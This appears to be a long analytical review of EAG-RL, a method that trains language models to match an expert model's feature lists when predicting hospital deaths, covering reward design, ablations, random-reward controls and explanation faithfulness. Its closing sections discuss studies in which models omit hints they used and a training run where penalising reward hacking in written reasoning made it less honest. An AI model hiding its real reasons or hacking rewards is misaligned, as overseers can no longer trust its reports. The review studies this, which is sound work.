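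The sum of the advantages also depends on how the rewards are related. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards reinforce each other in the sum, which would happen here if responses with good lists usually had good predictions. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that when rewards conflict, adding their separate advantages still weights them implicitly, and that they still interfere with each other when they update the same model.

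A constraint replaces the fixed weight with a target. In EAG-RL, a developer could require an average Jaccard similarity of 0.40 and adjust the weight on overlap after each update:

new weight = old weight + step size × (target − average similarity), with a minimum of 0

With an average of 0.30 and a step size of 0.5, the weight would rise by 0.05. Once the average passed 0.40, the weight would fall again, and copying the expert more closely would add less to the model's reward. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) uses this kind of adjustment to make image models reason more consistently, and notes that fixed weights set a single compromise and cannot enforce a minimum. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the rewards must be normalised separately for such constraints to work properly under GRPO.

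### When the expert's list is wrong

None of these methods checks the expert. Suppose ConCare's list is wrong for a patient who died, and the model writes three responses. The table gives their advantages under four rules, where the gate and the product both require a risk above 0.5:

| Response | EAG-RL's sum | Sum with a gate | Product | Separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.85, one match | +0.31 | +0.43 | −0.51 | −0.14 |
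| Risk 0.85, four matches | +1.04 | +0.95 | +1.40 | +0.71 |
| Risk 0.25, four matches | −1.35 | −1.38 | −0.89 | −0.57 |

Every rule favours the accurate response that copies the wrong list. The product and the separate advantages also make the first response less likely, although it predicted the death and mostly ignored the bad evidence. The gated sum looks like the safest of the four rules when the expert is unreliable.

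When every response in a group gives the same wrong risk, the gate and the product also avoid reinforcing any of them, because every advantage is 0. Separate advantages would still reinforce the response with the best match.

The effect of a constraint depends on its target. A modest target for average overlap lets the model disagree with ConCare about some patients. If the target is too high, the weight on overlap keeps rising while the model falls short, and may eventually overwhelm the outcome reward. A developer could instead maximise overlap while keeping the average outcome reward above a set level. This would protect overall accuracy, but not the accuracy of the prediction for any particular patient.

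Occasional expert errors may matter less than consistent ones. In Damani and colleagues' arithmetic task, 10% of the example solutions involved cheating, but the trained model cheated only about 1% of the time. Their second model learned what the examples were generally like, so the majority without cheating outweighed the rest. EAG-RL compares each response with one list for one patient, so no other list within the group can offset a wrong one. Random errors may still average out across patients, but a shortcut that experts repeat would not.

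EAG-RL could use ConCare's predictions to limit the damage. If ConCare gave a patient who died a risk of only 0.20, a developer could give overlap with ConCare's list a fifth of its usual weight. But group normalisation would cancel that discount whenever the model's responses for that patient all gave the same risk. Leaving out the overlap score for patients whom ConCare predicted badly would avoid this problem, but training would still reward overlap with ConCare's list when ConCare made a correct prediction for the wrong reasons.

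## Whether the accuracy gains come from the expert's evidence

EAG-RL makes language models better at predicting deaths, but this alone doesn't show that ConCare's lists are the reason. The method also includes a new prompt, fine-tuning on the model's own best responses, a reward for accurate predictions and a looser limit on some updates. Even the alignment reward could help for reasons unrelated to which features ConCare highlights. Researchers have found cases in image models and mathematics where random training signals raised accuracy almost as much as real ones.

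### EAG-RL against prompting, GRPO and DAPO

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested each model on predicting deaths at Tongji Hospital, deaths in MIMIC-IV and readmissions in MIMIC-IV, with 200 test patients per dataset. They report AUROC and AUPRC multiplied by 100.

Their headline result is an average improvement of 14.62% over prompting. They don't give the formula, but it is probably similar to averaging the relative gains over the best of their three prompts across all 18 scores, which gives about 14.8%. In absolute terms, the average gain is 6.3 points. The relative figure depends heavily on AUPRC for deaths in MIMIC-IV, where scores start so low that a rise from 15.08 to 23.99 counts as 59%. Without the three AUPRC scores for those deaths, the average relative gain falls to about 11%.

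That comparison is between trained and untrained models, so it can't show which part of the training helped. A fairer test starts from the same warmed-up model and continues with GRPO or DAPO, using only the outcome reward. The AUPRC scores were:

| Model and task | Best prompt | Warm-up only | Then GRPO | Then DAPO | EAG-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Tongji deaths | 73.26 | 77.60 | 78.52 | 77.88 | 82.95 |
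| Qwen 7B, MIMIC-IV deaths | 15.08 | 17.90 | 19.53 | 19.71 | 23.99 |
| Qwen 7B, readmissions | 26.53 | 28.00 | 26.03 | 26.74 | 29.92 |
| Llama 8B, Tongji deaths | 67.75 | 74.39 | 72.17 | 72.19 | 76.36 |
| Llama 8B, MIMIC-IV deaths | 12.71 | 13.16 | 15.64 | 13.82 | 12.51 |
| Llama 8B, readmissions | 27.06 | 27.04 | 25.52 | 26.83 | 27.99 |
| Qwen 3B, Tongji deaths | 59.07 | 67.91 | 68.70 | 72.32 | 73.46 |
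| Qwen 3B, MIMIC-IV deaths | 12.69 | 14.62 | 16.18 | 15.42 | 17.95 |
| Qwen 3B, readmissions | 28.35 | 29.62 | 26.17 | 28.14 | 31.76 |

EAG-RL beat both alternatives in 17 of 18 comparisons when AUROC is included. The exception is Llama's AUPRC for deaths in MIMIC-IV, where EAG-RL did worse than GRPO, DAPO, the warm-up and the best prompt. The 18 comparisons are far from independent, because they reuse the same patients and each model has two scores per task. Still, the consistency suggests that the reinforcement stage has some real advantage over plain GRPO.

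The advantage is least convincing for readmissions. Guessing would score about 26.5, since 53 of the 200 patients were readmitted, and no model scored far above that. GRPO and DAPO left every model worse at predicting readmissions than it was after the warm-up. EAG-RL improved on the warm-up by only 1 to 2 points, so its lead comes largely from avoiding that loss.

EAG-RL's reinforcement stage adds the alignment reward to plain GRPO and uses an adaptive limit that allows larger updates when the model was unsure about its list. The table doesn't show how much each change contributes. It also doesn't show the expert's full influence, because all three methods share a warm-up whose examples were selected partly using ConCare's lists.

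### Removing the alignment reward

Fang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by removing one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without the alignment reward, AUPRC fell from 82.95 to 76.64 at Tongji and from 23.99 to 20.32 for deaths in MIMIC-IV. They conclude that expert attention is a valuable form of supervision.

The scores are too noisy to give much confidence in this. When Fang and colleagues resampled the test patients 100 times, the two Tongji scores had standard deviations of 3.64 and 4.40, and the two MIMIC-IV scores had standard deviations of 6.97 and 5.61. If the errors were independent, the difference between the two versions would have a standard deviation of 5.7 at Tongji and 8.9 in MIMIC-IV, compared with drops of 6.3 and 3.7 points. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both versions were tested on the same patients.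 Calculating the difference within each resample would account for this, but Fang and colleagues don't report that calculation.

The MIMIC-IV result also depends on only 17 deaths. AUPRC averages one number per death, so a single patient can contribute up to 5.9 points, more than the whole difference.

Resampling patients also doesn't measure how much accuracy varies between training runs. Fang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and another run with the same settings could have scored several points higher or lower. They chose which version of each model to test by its score on a validation set, which at Tongji had only 21 patients.

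A stranger result appears when the ablation is set beside the earlier comparison with GRPO. Removing the adaptive limit while keeping the alignment reward did more damage than removing the alignment reward. Together, the experiments cover all four combinations, shown here with AUPRC for deaths at Tongji and in MIMIC-IV:

| Reward | Fixed limit | Adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 78.52 / 19.53 | 76.64 / 20.32 |
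| Outcome and alignment | 72.71 / 14.82 | 82.95 / 23.99 |

With the adaptive limit, the alignment reward seems to add 6.3 and 3.7 points. With a fixed limit, it seems to cost 5.8 and 4.7. (This assumes that the two versions with a fixed limit used the same one, and that removing the alignment reward left the warm-up unchanged, neither of which Fang and colleagues specify.)

The two components may depend on each other. An alignment reward could push the model towards the same few features for every patient, because patients often share the usual risk factors, and the adaptive limit might counteract this. But the whole pattern could also be due to chance, since each of the four combinations was trained only once. Repeating each combination five times would probably be enough to tell whether an effect this large is real.

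HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model without any EAG-RL training, scored 77.31 on the Tongji data and 20.33 on MIMIC-IV, about the same as EAG-RL without the alignment reward.

### Shuffled features and a second hospital

Fang and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether EAG-RL had learned more than patterns specific to its training data. In the first, they shuffled between 20% and 100% of the features in each MIMIC-IV test record. ConCare's accuracy dropped sharply, while EAG-RL stayed more accurate than the untrained Qwen model at every level of shuffling.

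ConCare's failure when the features are shuffled is unsurprising, because it identifies features by position and would process glucose as pH if the two were swapped. A language model's input includes the name beside each value, so the order should matter much less, with or without EAG-RL. The test therefore mostly compares two input formats. Shuffling may also have lowered EAG-RL's scores, since the chart of its results has labels only up to 65 for AUROC and 18 for AUPRC, while it scored 77.21 and 23.99 on ordinary records.

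The second test is more informative. The models trained on MIMIC-IV and then predicted deaths at Tongji, which has different patients and codes its records differently. The conference version by Fang and colleagues gives the scores:

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| EAG-RL | 87.58 | 80.77 |
| Untrained Qwen 7B | 81.66 | 73.26 |
| Qwen 7B with ordinary fine-tuning | 79.81 | 74.91 |
| ConCare | 63.73 | 66.54 |

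EAG-RL did almost as well as the version trained at Tongji, which scored 87.70 and 82.95. It also beat its teacher, ConCare, by 24 points of AUROC. A student model can therefore learn from ConCare's lists without doing as badly as ConCare on unfamiliar records.

However, the untrained model was already 18 points ahead of ConCare, so about three quarters of the gap existed before any training. The remaining 6 points come from EAG-RL training as a whole. Fang and colleagues didn't include a model trained on outcome rewards alone in this test, and such a model might have transferred just as well.

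The lists ConCare gave during training may still have been good despite its poor result at Tongji, because they described MIMIC-IV patients, whose records had the format it was built for. The main results don't include ConCare, so they don't show how it compares with EAG-RL on MIMIC-IV. Earlier comparisons favoured specialised networks, so EAG-RL may do better than ConCare at Tongji but worse on MIMIC-IV.

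### The missing control

None of these experiments replaces ConCare's lists with worse ones. Removing the alignment reward removes the expert's evidence along with every other effect that an extra reward has on training.

When the lists are scored, training continues to change the model even if all eight of its responses give a patient nearly the same risk. The score may also encourage the model to discuss more of the record or to try different lists. None of these effects requires the expert to be right, and some would occur if the expert's list were replaced with random features.

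Three substitute lists would help to find out what matters:

| List used in place of ConCare's | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Five random features | An extra reward that varies between responses | All medical information |
| ConCare's list for another patient | How often ConCare highlights each feature | The connection to this patient |
| ConCare's five most common features, for everyone | The usual risk factors | All differences between patients |

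If random lists worked as well as ConCare's, the expert's knowledge would have contributed nothing measurable. If only other patients' lists and the fixed list worked as well, the model would have benefited from learning the usual risk factors, which a developer could write down without training ConCare. ConCare's lists would have to clearly beat all three controls to show that the evidence for individual patients matters. Other patients' lists should teach almost the same thing as the fixed list, only with more noise, because a model rewarded for matching them does best by always naming the most common features.

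The experiment would also have to repeat the warm-up, because ConCare's lists influence both stages. It would need to keep the adaptive limit, which appears to interact with the reward, and train each version several times.

Results from two experiments suggest that the control could change the conclusion. In the film-review experiment by Yessenalina and colleagues, highlighting random sentences gave nearly half the benefit of human highlights. In EAG-RL, Tongji's training set has only 140 patients, compared with 8,750 in MIMIC-IV's. If the ConCare model that supplied Tongji's lists learned from those 140 patients, it was probably a much weaker expert than the one for MIMIC-IV, yet the alignment reward seemed to help more at Tongji.

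### Random highlights in visual question answering

Researchers have already run this control in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. Models often ignore the image and give whichever answer is most common for that kind of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by using different proportions of answers in training and testing. For instance, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training questions but less common in the test questions.

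Two methods, HINT and SCR, use human evidence to make models rely on the image. Both measure how sensitive the model's answer is to each region of the image. HINT penalises the model if its ranking of the regions differs from a human ranking. SCR penalises it if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Each method raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 points, and their developers attributed the gains to the human evidence.

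Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with human highlights and with useless ones. The irrelevant highlights reversed the human scores, so the least important regions became the most important. The random ones either stayed the same throughout training or changed on every pass through the data. They averaged the test accuracy over five runs:

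| Highlights | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences in accuracy between the kinds of highlights were not statistically significant. HINT trained on human highlights and HINT trained on useless ones were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

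Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. In their explanation, the extra penalty stopped the model from fitting its training data too closely, which partly removed its bias towards answers that were common there. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. With human highlights, HINT raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes/no questions but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions with numerical answers, which depend far more on looking at the right objects. On another dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

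To test this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the highlights and added a penalty that pushed the model's score for every possible answer towards zero, including the correct one. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

With human highlights, HINT raised the correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with about 0.05 for random highlights. Agreement and accuracy both improved, but the better agreement evidently wasn't what improved accuracy. Likewise, an EAG-RL result showing that overlap and AUPRC rose together wouldn't establish that the greater overlap caused the gain in AUPRC.

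Forgetting which outcome is common probably doesn't explain EAG-RL's gains, because its main test sets have nearly the same death rates as its training sets. AUROC and AUPRC also don't change if a model raises every patient's predicted risk without changing the ranking. But a random list could still help in other ways, and only the control could rule that out.

### Highlights that have to be right

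Two years later, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that human highlights can improve visual question answering when training uses them differently. They combined the usual training with four other objectives:

- The model should answer correctly when it sees only the important regions.
- It should be uncertain when it sees only the unimportant ones.
- Unimportant regions should have little influence on its answer.
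- Its ranking of the regions should agree with the human one.

They tested the same model as Shrestha and colleagues on three datasets, again with different proportions of answers in training and testing, and included random highlights as a control:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| VisFIS, real highlights | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
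| VisFIS, random highlights | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

The model did worse with random highlights than with none, so the gains from VisFIS must depend on the content of the real highlights. HINT and SCR again did little better than the ordinary model.

The reason is probably that VisFIS hides parts of the image. If the highlights are random, training may remove the object that the question is about and still penalize the model for a wrong answer, so bad evidence can reduce accuracy. EAG-RL's reward hides nothing, so a model could match a random list and still base its prediction on the whole record. EAG-RL is closer to HINT and SCR in this respect, and its accuracy may be less sensitive to bad evidence.

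A counterargument is that the fourth objective, which only rewards agreement, raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 36.80% to 41.61% on its own. But this objective acts on the model's gradients, so the model can't satisfy it just by writing a different list. CLEVR-XAI is also an unusually favourable case, because the program that creates each question also identifies exactly which objects matter, while nothing comparable guarantees that ConCare's lists are correct.

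Models that agreed more with the human highlights weren't always more accurate. The complete VisFIS model was the most accurate on CLEVR-XAI, but its rank correlation with the highlights was 0.23, below the ordinary model's 0.29. Training for agreement alone raised the correlation to 0.37 but improved accuracy less.

Ying and colleagues then examined about 4 million individual predictions. When an explanation was faithful, the answer was right about 90% of the time if the explanation agreed most with the human highlights and about 12.5% of the time if it agreed least. When an explanation was unfaithful, agreement barely predicted whether the answer was right. Matching ConCare may therefore be a sign of a good prediction only if the model used the features on its list.

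They also tested whether measuring how much a model relies on the right regions helps predict which models do best under changed conditions. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the changed test, and adding those measures lowered the correlation to 0.852. Even a real improvement in a model's reasons may not help much in predicting how it will perform at another hospital.

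### Random rewards for language models

The image models are much older and smaller than those in EAG-RL, but similar results have appeared with GRPO. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and replaced the reward for correct answers with increasingly poor substitutes. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Rewards for correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewards for particular wrong answers by 24.1, and rewards assigned by coin toss by 21.4.

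A random reward can't teach the model which answers are right. In GRPO its average advantage is zero, so it is equally likely to reinforce correct and incorrect responses. Shao and colleagues found that training strengthened the model's existing habit of writing Python code, which it had no way to run. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with poor rewards raised the share of responses with code to 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it.

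They trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on updates, which gives unlikely tokens less room to rise than likely ones. Random upward and downward updates therefore don't quite cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. When they removed the limit, random rewards no longer reliably raised accuracy. EAG-RL's adaptive limit changes this part of GRPO, which is another reason to include it in a control with random lists.

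The effect of random rewards depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say large gains on Qwen models can appear without "genuine capability improvements", and recommend testing any new reward on several model families.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) later disagreed about the cause in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same Qwen model, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its effect was too small to provide a useful signal. Accuracy often improved without the limit and could decline with it. They also got gains from random rewards with a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses. In one run without the limit, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then collapsed. A smaller Qwen-Math model didn't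 show similar gains.

Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because most of their responses are already correct, so random rewards do them less harm. This is a better explanation of why a strong model remains stable than of why it improves.

Another possible explanation for the gains is that the models had memorised the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1-8B only 3.8%. On a newer, clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

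*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also suggests that the prompt matters. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper proposes that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour even without a real problem to solve, and that some random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

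EAG-RL improved on the best prompt by an average of about 20% for each of the two Qwen models, but by only 5% for Llama. The gains over prompting may therefore be partly due to Qwen models responding readily to almost any kind of training.

EAG-RL's lead over GRPO is harder to explain this way, because both methods started from the same warmed-up models and GRPO also received a real outcome reward. When predicting deaths in the Tongji data, the lead in AUPRC was similar for all three models, at 4.4, 4.2 and 4.8 points. Memorised answers are probably a smaller problem with hospital records than with a public mathematics test. These points suggest that the lead isn't specific to Qwen, but they don't show that ConCare's lists produced it.

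### Learning the pattern of a rationale

A model can also learn the form of expert reasoning without all of its content. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) studied tasks where the same procedure works every time. In their main task, a model reads two passages from company documents and decides whether a number in each refers to the same fact. It has to locate the numbers, interpret them, match the names and dates, and compare the results.

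They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on human rationales, then used reinforcement learning with outcome rewards on 100,000 questions without rationales. Next, they cut the number of rationales and had GPT-4.1 deliberately introduce errors into a quarter of those that were left:

| Rationales for fine-tuning | Final F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.3 |
| 10,000 human rationales | 78.4 |
| 1,000 human rationales | 77.2 |
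| 1,000, with a quarter made wrong | 77.7 |

Seeing rationales clearly helped, but errors in a quarter of them did no visible harm. However, the quality and number of rationales mattered immediately after fine-tuning. At that stage, F1 on annual reports was 59.4 with 10,000 rationales and 49.1 with 1,000, but reinforcement learning then reduced the gap to 0.9 points.

Pang and colleagues also replaced the human rationales with ones written by a larger language model. They gave it a description of the procedure and two human examples, but not the answers. With 1,000 of these rationales, the F1 on annual reports was 83.6, compared with 83.2 with 10,000 human ones. On a second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, the score was 87.9 with 1,000 model-written rationales and 87.2 with 1,000 human ones. Using the larger model's raw reasoning instead gave lower scores, 79.4 on annual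 reports and 85.6 on transactions, so the form of the rationales affected the results.

EAG-RL's results show that the form of the reasoning can raise accuracy by itself. Prompting the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to work through subquestions raised its AUPRC at Tongji from 64.27 to 73.26, a larger gain than the alignment reward seemed to add later. The warm-up may also help mainly by training the model to follow this procedure routinely, regardless of which features it lists.

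The comparison is limited because three quarters of the altered rationales were still correct, and Pang and colleagues used them for fine-tuning, not as the standard for a reward. Their reinforcement learning stage also had 100,000 questions to correct errors learned in fine-tuning, while EAG-RL had 140 patients at Tongji. Errors in the expert's evidence could matter more with so little data. A simple test would be to choose the warm-up examples by their predictions alone, ignoring ConCare's lists, and see whether the final model predicts any worse.

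## Whether the listed features are the ones the model used

Suppose someone ran the missing control, and ConCare's real lists improved predictions more than random ones did. Training would then have made the model more accurate and more likely to name ConCare's features. The features the model lists still might not be the ones that determined its predictions.

### Why overlap can rise

A model's average Jaccard similarity to the expert can rise for at least three reasons:

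- It relies on the expert's features more than it did before.
- It learns to name the expert's features but makes its predictions in the same way as before.
- It learns a standard list that suits most patients.

Learning only to name features can still make the model's list more accurate. Before training, the model left age off its list for the 81-year-old woman, but it may have used her age in its prediction. If so, the later list describes the same prediction more accurately. If the model didn't use her age either before or after training, the later list is misleading. The score rises by the same amount in both cases.

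A standard list can do surprisingly well. Suppose a model writes "age & sex, pH, glucose, systolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation" for everyone. The first expert list below is the real one for the 81-year-old, and the other four are invented:

| Patient | Expert list | Shared | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 81-year-old | Age & sex, pH, glucose, height, systolic pressure | 4 | 0.67 |
| Pneumonia | Age & sex, pH, oxygen saturation, inspired oxygen, respiratory rate | 3 | 0.43 |
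| Blood infection | Age & sex, systolic pressure, oxygen saturation, temperature, heart rate | 3 | 0.43 |
| Diabetic crisis | Age & sex, pH, glucose, respiratory rate, weight | 3 | 0.43 |
| Head injury | Age & sex and the four coma-scale entries | 1 | 0.11 |

Listing the same features for every patient gives an average overlap of 0.41. A model that read each record and matched two of the expert's five features every time would average only 0.25. Overlap could therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.41 while the model stopped adapting its list to the patient. The list for the head injury doesn't mention consciousness, but one bad score hardly affects the average.

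Scoring the model's lists against other patients' expert lists would detect whether it is writing a standard list, since a standard list would still average 0.41. Counting the different lists the model writes for the 200 test patients would also help.

Neither check shows which features the model used. A model might weigh the same five features for every patient, and then its standard list would be accurate. To find out, a researcher has to change something and see whether the prediction changes.

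### Editing the patient's record

The most direct test is to edit one feature in the record, run the model again and compare the two risks it gives. For the 81-year-old, a researcher could replace the pH readings of 7.13 and 7.16 with a normal 7.40. The model's responses vary by chance, so the researcher needs several responses for each version of the record. The researcher also has to edit features not on the list, because the model may depend on one of those instead.

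Here are invented results for two models that both wrote the trained model's list (glucose, diastolic pressure, pH, age, sex) and gave her a risk of 0.85:

| Edit | On the list? | Risk from a model that uses its list | Risk from a model that only names features |
|---|---|---|---|
| pH to 7.40 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Age from 81 to 45 | Yes | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Glucose to 110 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Inspired oxygen to 21% (ordinary air) | No | 0.82 | 0.52 |

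The second model bases its prediction largely on how much oxygen the staff gave her, which is a treatment decision and could be a shortcut. Both models have the same Jaccard similarity to ConCare.

Running the same edits before and after training would show what training changed. If lowering her age reduces the predicted risk only after training, the model has started to use age. If it reduced the predicted risk just as much before training, the model already used age and has only started to report it.

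When a researcher changes a patient's data, both the model's new risk estimate and its new list of features matter. If the researcher lowered the patient's coma score from 15 to 3, the lowest possible, the estimated risk should rise sharply and a coma-scale entry should appear on the list. If the model raised the risk but wrote the same list as before, it would be relying on something the list omits.

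Fang and colleagues shuffled the order of the features but didn't remove or change any values. Editing each of the 18 features for all 200 test patients, with eight responses per edit, would take 28,800 responses. One pass through the MIMIC-IV training set takes 70,000, so the test is feasible.

The results would need careful interpretation, mainly because many features are related. If a researcher deletes systolic pressure, the model still has the diastolic and mean pressures, so its risk estimate may barely change even if it relied on low blood pressure. The coma scale is an extreme case because the model can recover a deleted total by adding the other three entries. Editing related features together avoids this problem, but it can't show which of them the model used. A similar problem arises when several findings would each justify a high risk estimate. If the woman's acidic blood and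 her age both do, editing only one may change the estimate little.

Edits can also make an unused feature look important. Setting systolic pressure to 60 while leaving mean pressure at 82 creates an impossible record, because the average would exceed the peak, and the model may react to the contradiction. Deleting a value can add information. Staff often order a test because they suspect a problem, so a missing pH may suggest that nobody was worried about it. Substituting values from several other patients avoids missing values but can still create contradictions.

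These errors affect listed and unlisted features alike, so the difference between the two groups is more trustworthy than the result of any single edit. The difference would still be misleading if, for example, the listed features had more close substitutes than the unlisted ones.

### Replacing the list

A researcher can also leave the record unchanged, keep the model's response up to the list, substitute different features, and have the model write a new risk. This tests whether the written list affects the risk, not whether the features do. A model could use pH to decide on a risk while reading the record, then correctly list pH. Replacing the list wouldn't change the risk it gives, but the original list would still be faithful.

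The two tests are therefore most useful together:

| Editing the listed features | Replacing the list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk changes | Risk changes | The model uses the features, and the list also affects its answer |
| Risk changes | Risk stays the same | The model uses the features but settles on a risk before it lists them |
| Risk stays the same | Risk changes | The model responds to the names more than to the patient's values |
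| Risk stays the same | Risk stays the same | The list has little to do with the prediction |

If replacing the list never changes the risk, a better list can't directly produce a better prediction. The alignment reward could still help indirectly, for example by encouraging better subquestions.

In this test, the predicted risk may change simply because the response no longer makes sense. For example, a substitute list of "height, weight, temperature" after a long discussion of acidosis is unlike anything the model wrote in training. A list that the same model wrote for the same patient in another attempt would be a more natural substitute. The risk may also stay the same even if the model used the listed features, because the subquestions remain in place and may already contain everything it needs. Replacing the subquestions as well would show whether the written response as a whole matters,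 but not how much the list contributes.

### Stated reasons and actual influence

Other researchers have run similar tests on language models' explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) has the test closest to EAG-RL's task. It used 30 medical licensing exam questions, each describing a patient. GPT-4o identified the concepts in each question, such as the patient's age or vital signs, and rewrote the question with one concept removed. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each answered every original and edited question 50 times.

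Each concept gets two scores. Its actual effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with and without it, which is 0 if removing the concept changes nothing. If a question had two possible answers and removing the concept lowered the share of responses choosing one of them from 85% to 60%, the effect would be 0.18. The claimed effect is the share of explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores.

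The average correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. With only 30 questions, these figures are too rough to show which model was the most faithful (the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59). They suggest that the explanations contained some information about what mattered, but not a lot.

One question described a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asked for the best long-term treatment. These are some of Claude's scores:

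| Concept | Actual effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Removing mention of the patient's mental status changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept, but none of its explanations mentioned it. They cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which are sensible enough that an expert's list might well include both. A reward for overlap with that list would then favour the explanations Claude already gave.

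GPT-4o's edits were sometimes flawed. In a question about a heart attack, it treated the reason for the visit and the symptoms as separate concepts, although both were the same chest pain, sweating and nausea. When it removed one patient's sex, it deleted "man" but left "he" and "his". When it removed another patient's vital signs, it also deleted the body mass index. Hospital records in a fixed format would avoid most of these mistakes, because a program can edit exactly one value. Related features would still be a problem, for which Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once.

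They also give an example where swapping values exposes an omission. They had GPT-3.5 choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was about 1.4 times as long when it didn't mention the hint, so it wasn't leaving the hint out to be brief.

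A hint is something a model arguably shouldn't use, so models may disclose their use of ordinary evidence, such as blood pressure, more often. But doctors would most want to know about shortcuts, and a hint is more like a shortcut than like a blood test. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### Training a model to report its own weights

Training can make a model's account of its decisions more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences and tested whether the models could describe them. They made up 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and chose between two options that differed on those attributes. The researchers trained the models on 50 example choices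 per decision-maker and never showed them the weights.

The researchers used the models' choices on new pairs of options to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights without making a choice. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

They then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. In a final experiment, they used 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices:

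| Preferences | Training on correct reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Before | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Invented | After | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | Before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | After | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Models that had never learned the invented preferences gave reports that barely correlated with them (0.10 and −0.01). The gains also carried over to preferences that training hadn't instilled, so the models had learned more than a set of answers. For comparison, the highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

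This is encouraging for training a model to name its evidence, but Plunkett's target was different from EAG-RL's. In Plunkett's training, a correct report described, at least approximately, the weights that the model itself had learned to use, whereas EAG-RL's target is a list of what ConCare attended to. If a language model relies on inspired oxygen and ConCare doesn't, training like Plunkett's would teach the model to report inspired oxygen, while EAG-RL would teach it to list other features.

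Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were examining their own decision process. Learning a preference may also have taught the models to describe it without introspection. The study also tested only choices between two options with five numerical attributes, which is much simpler than predicting a death from a hospital record.

### When training acts on stated reasoning

A reward or penalty can also make stated reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). These measurements come from a small run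 that was not part of any production model.

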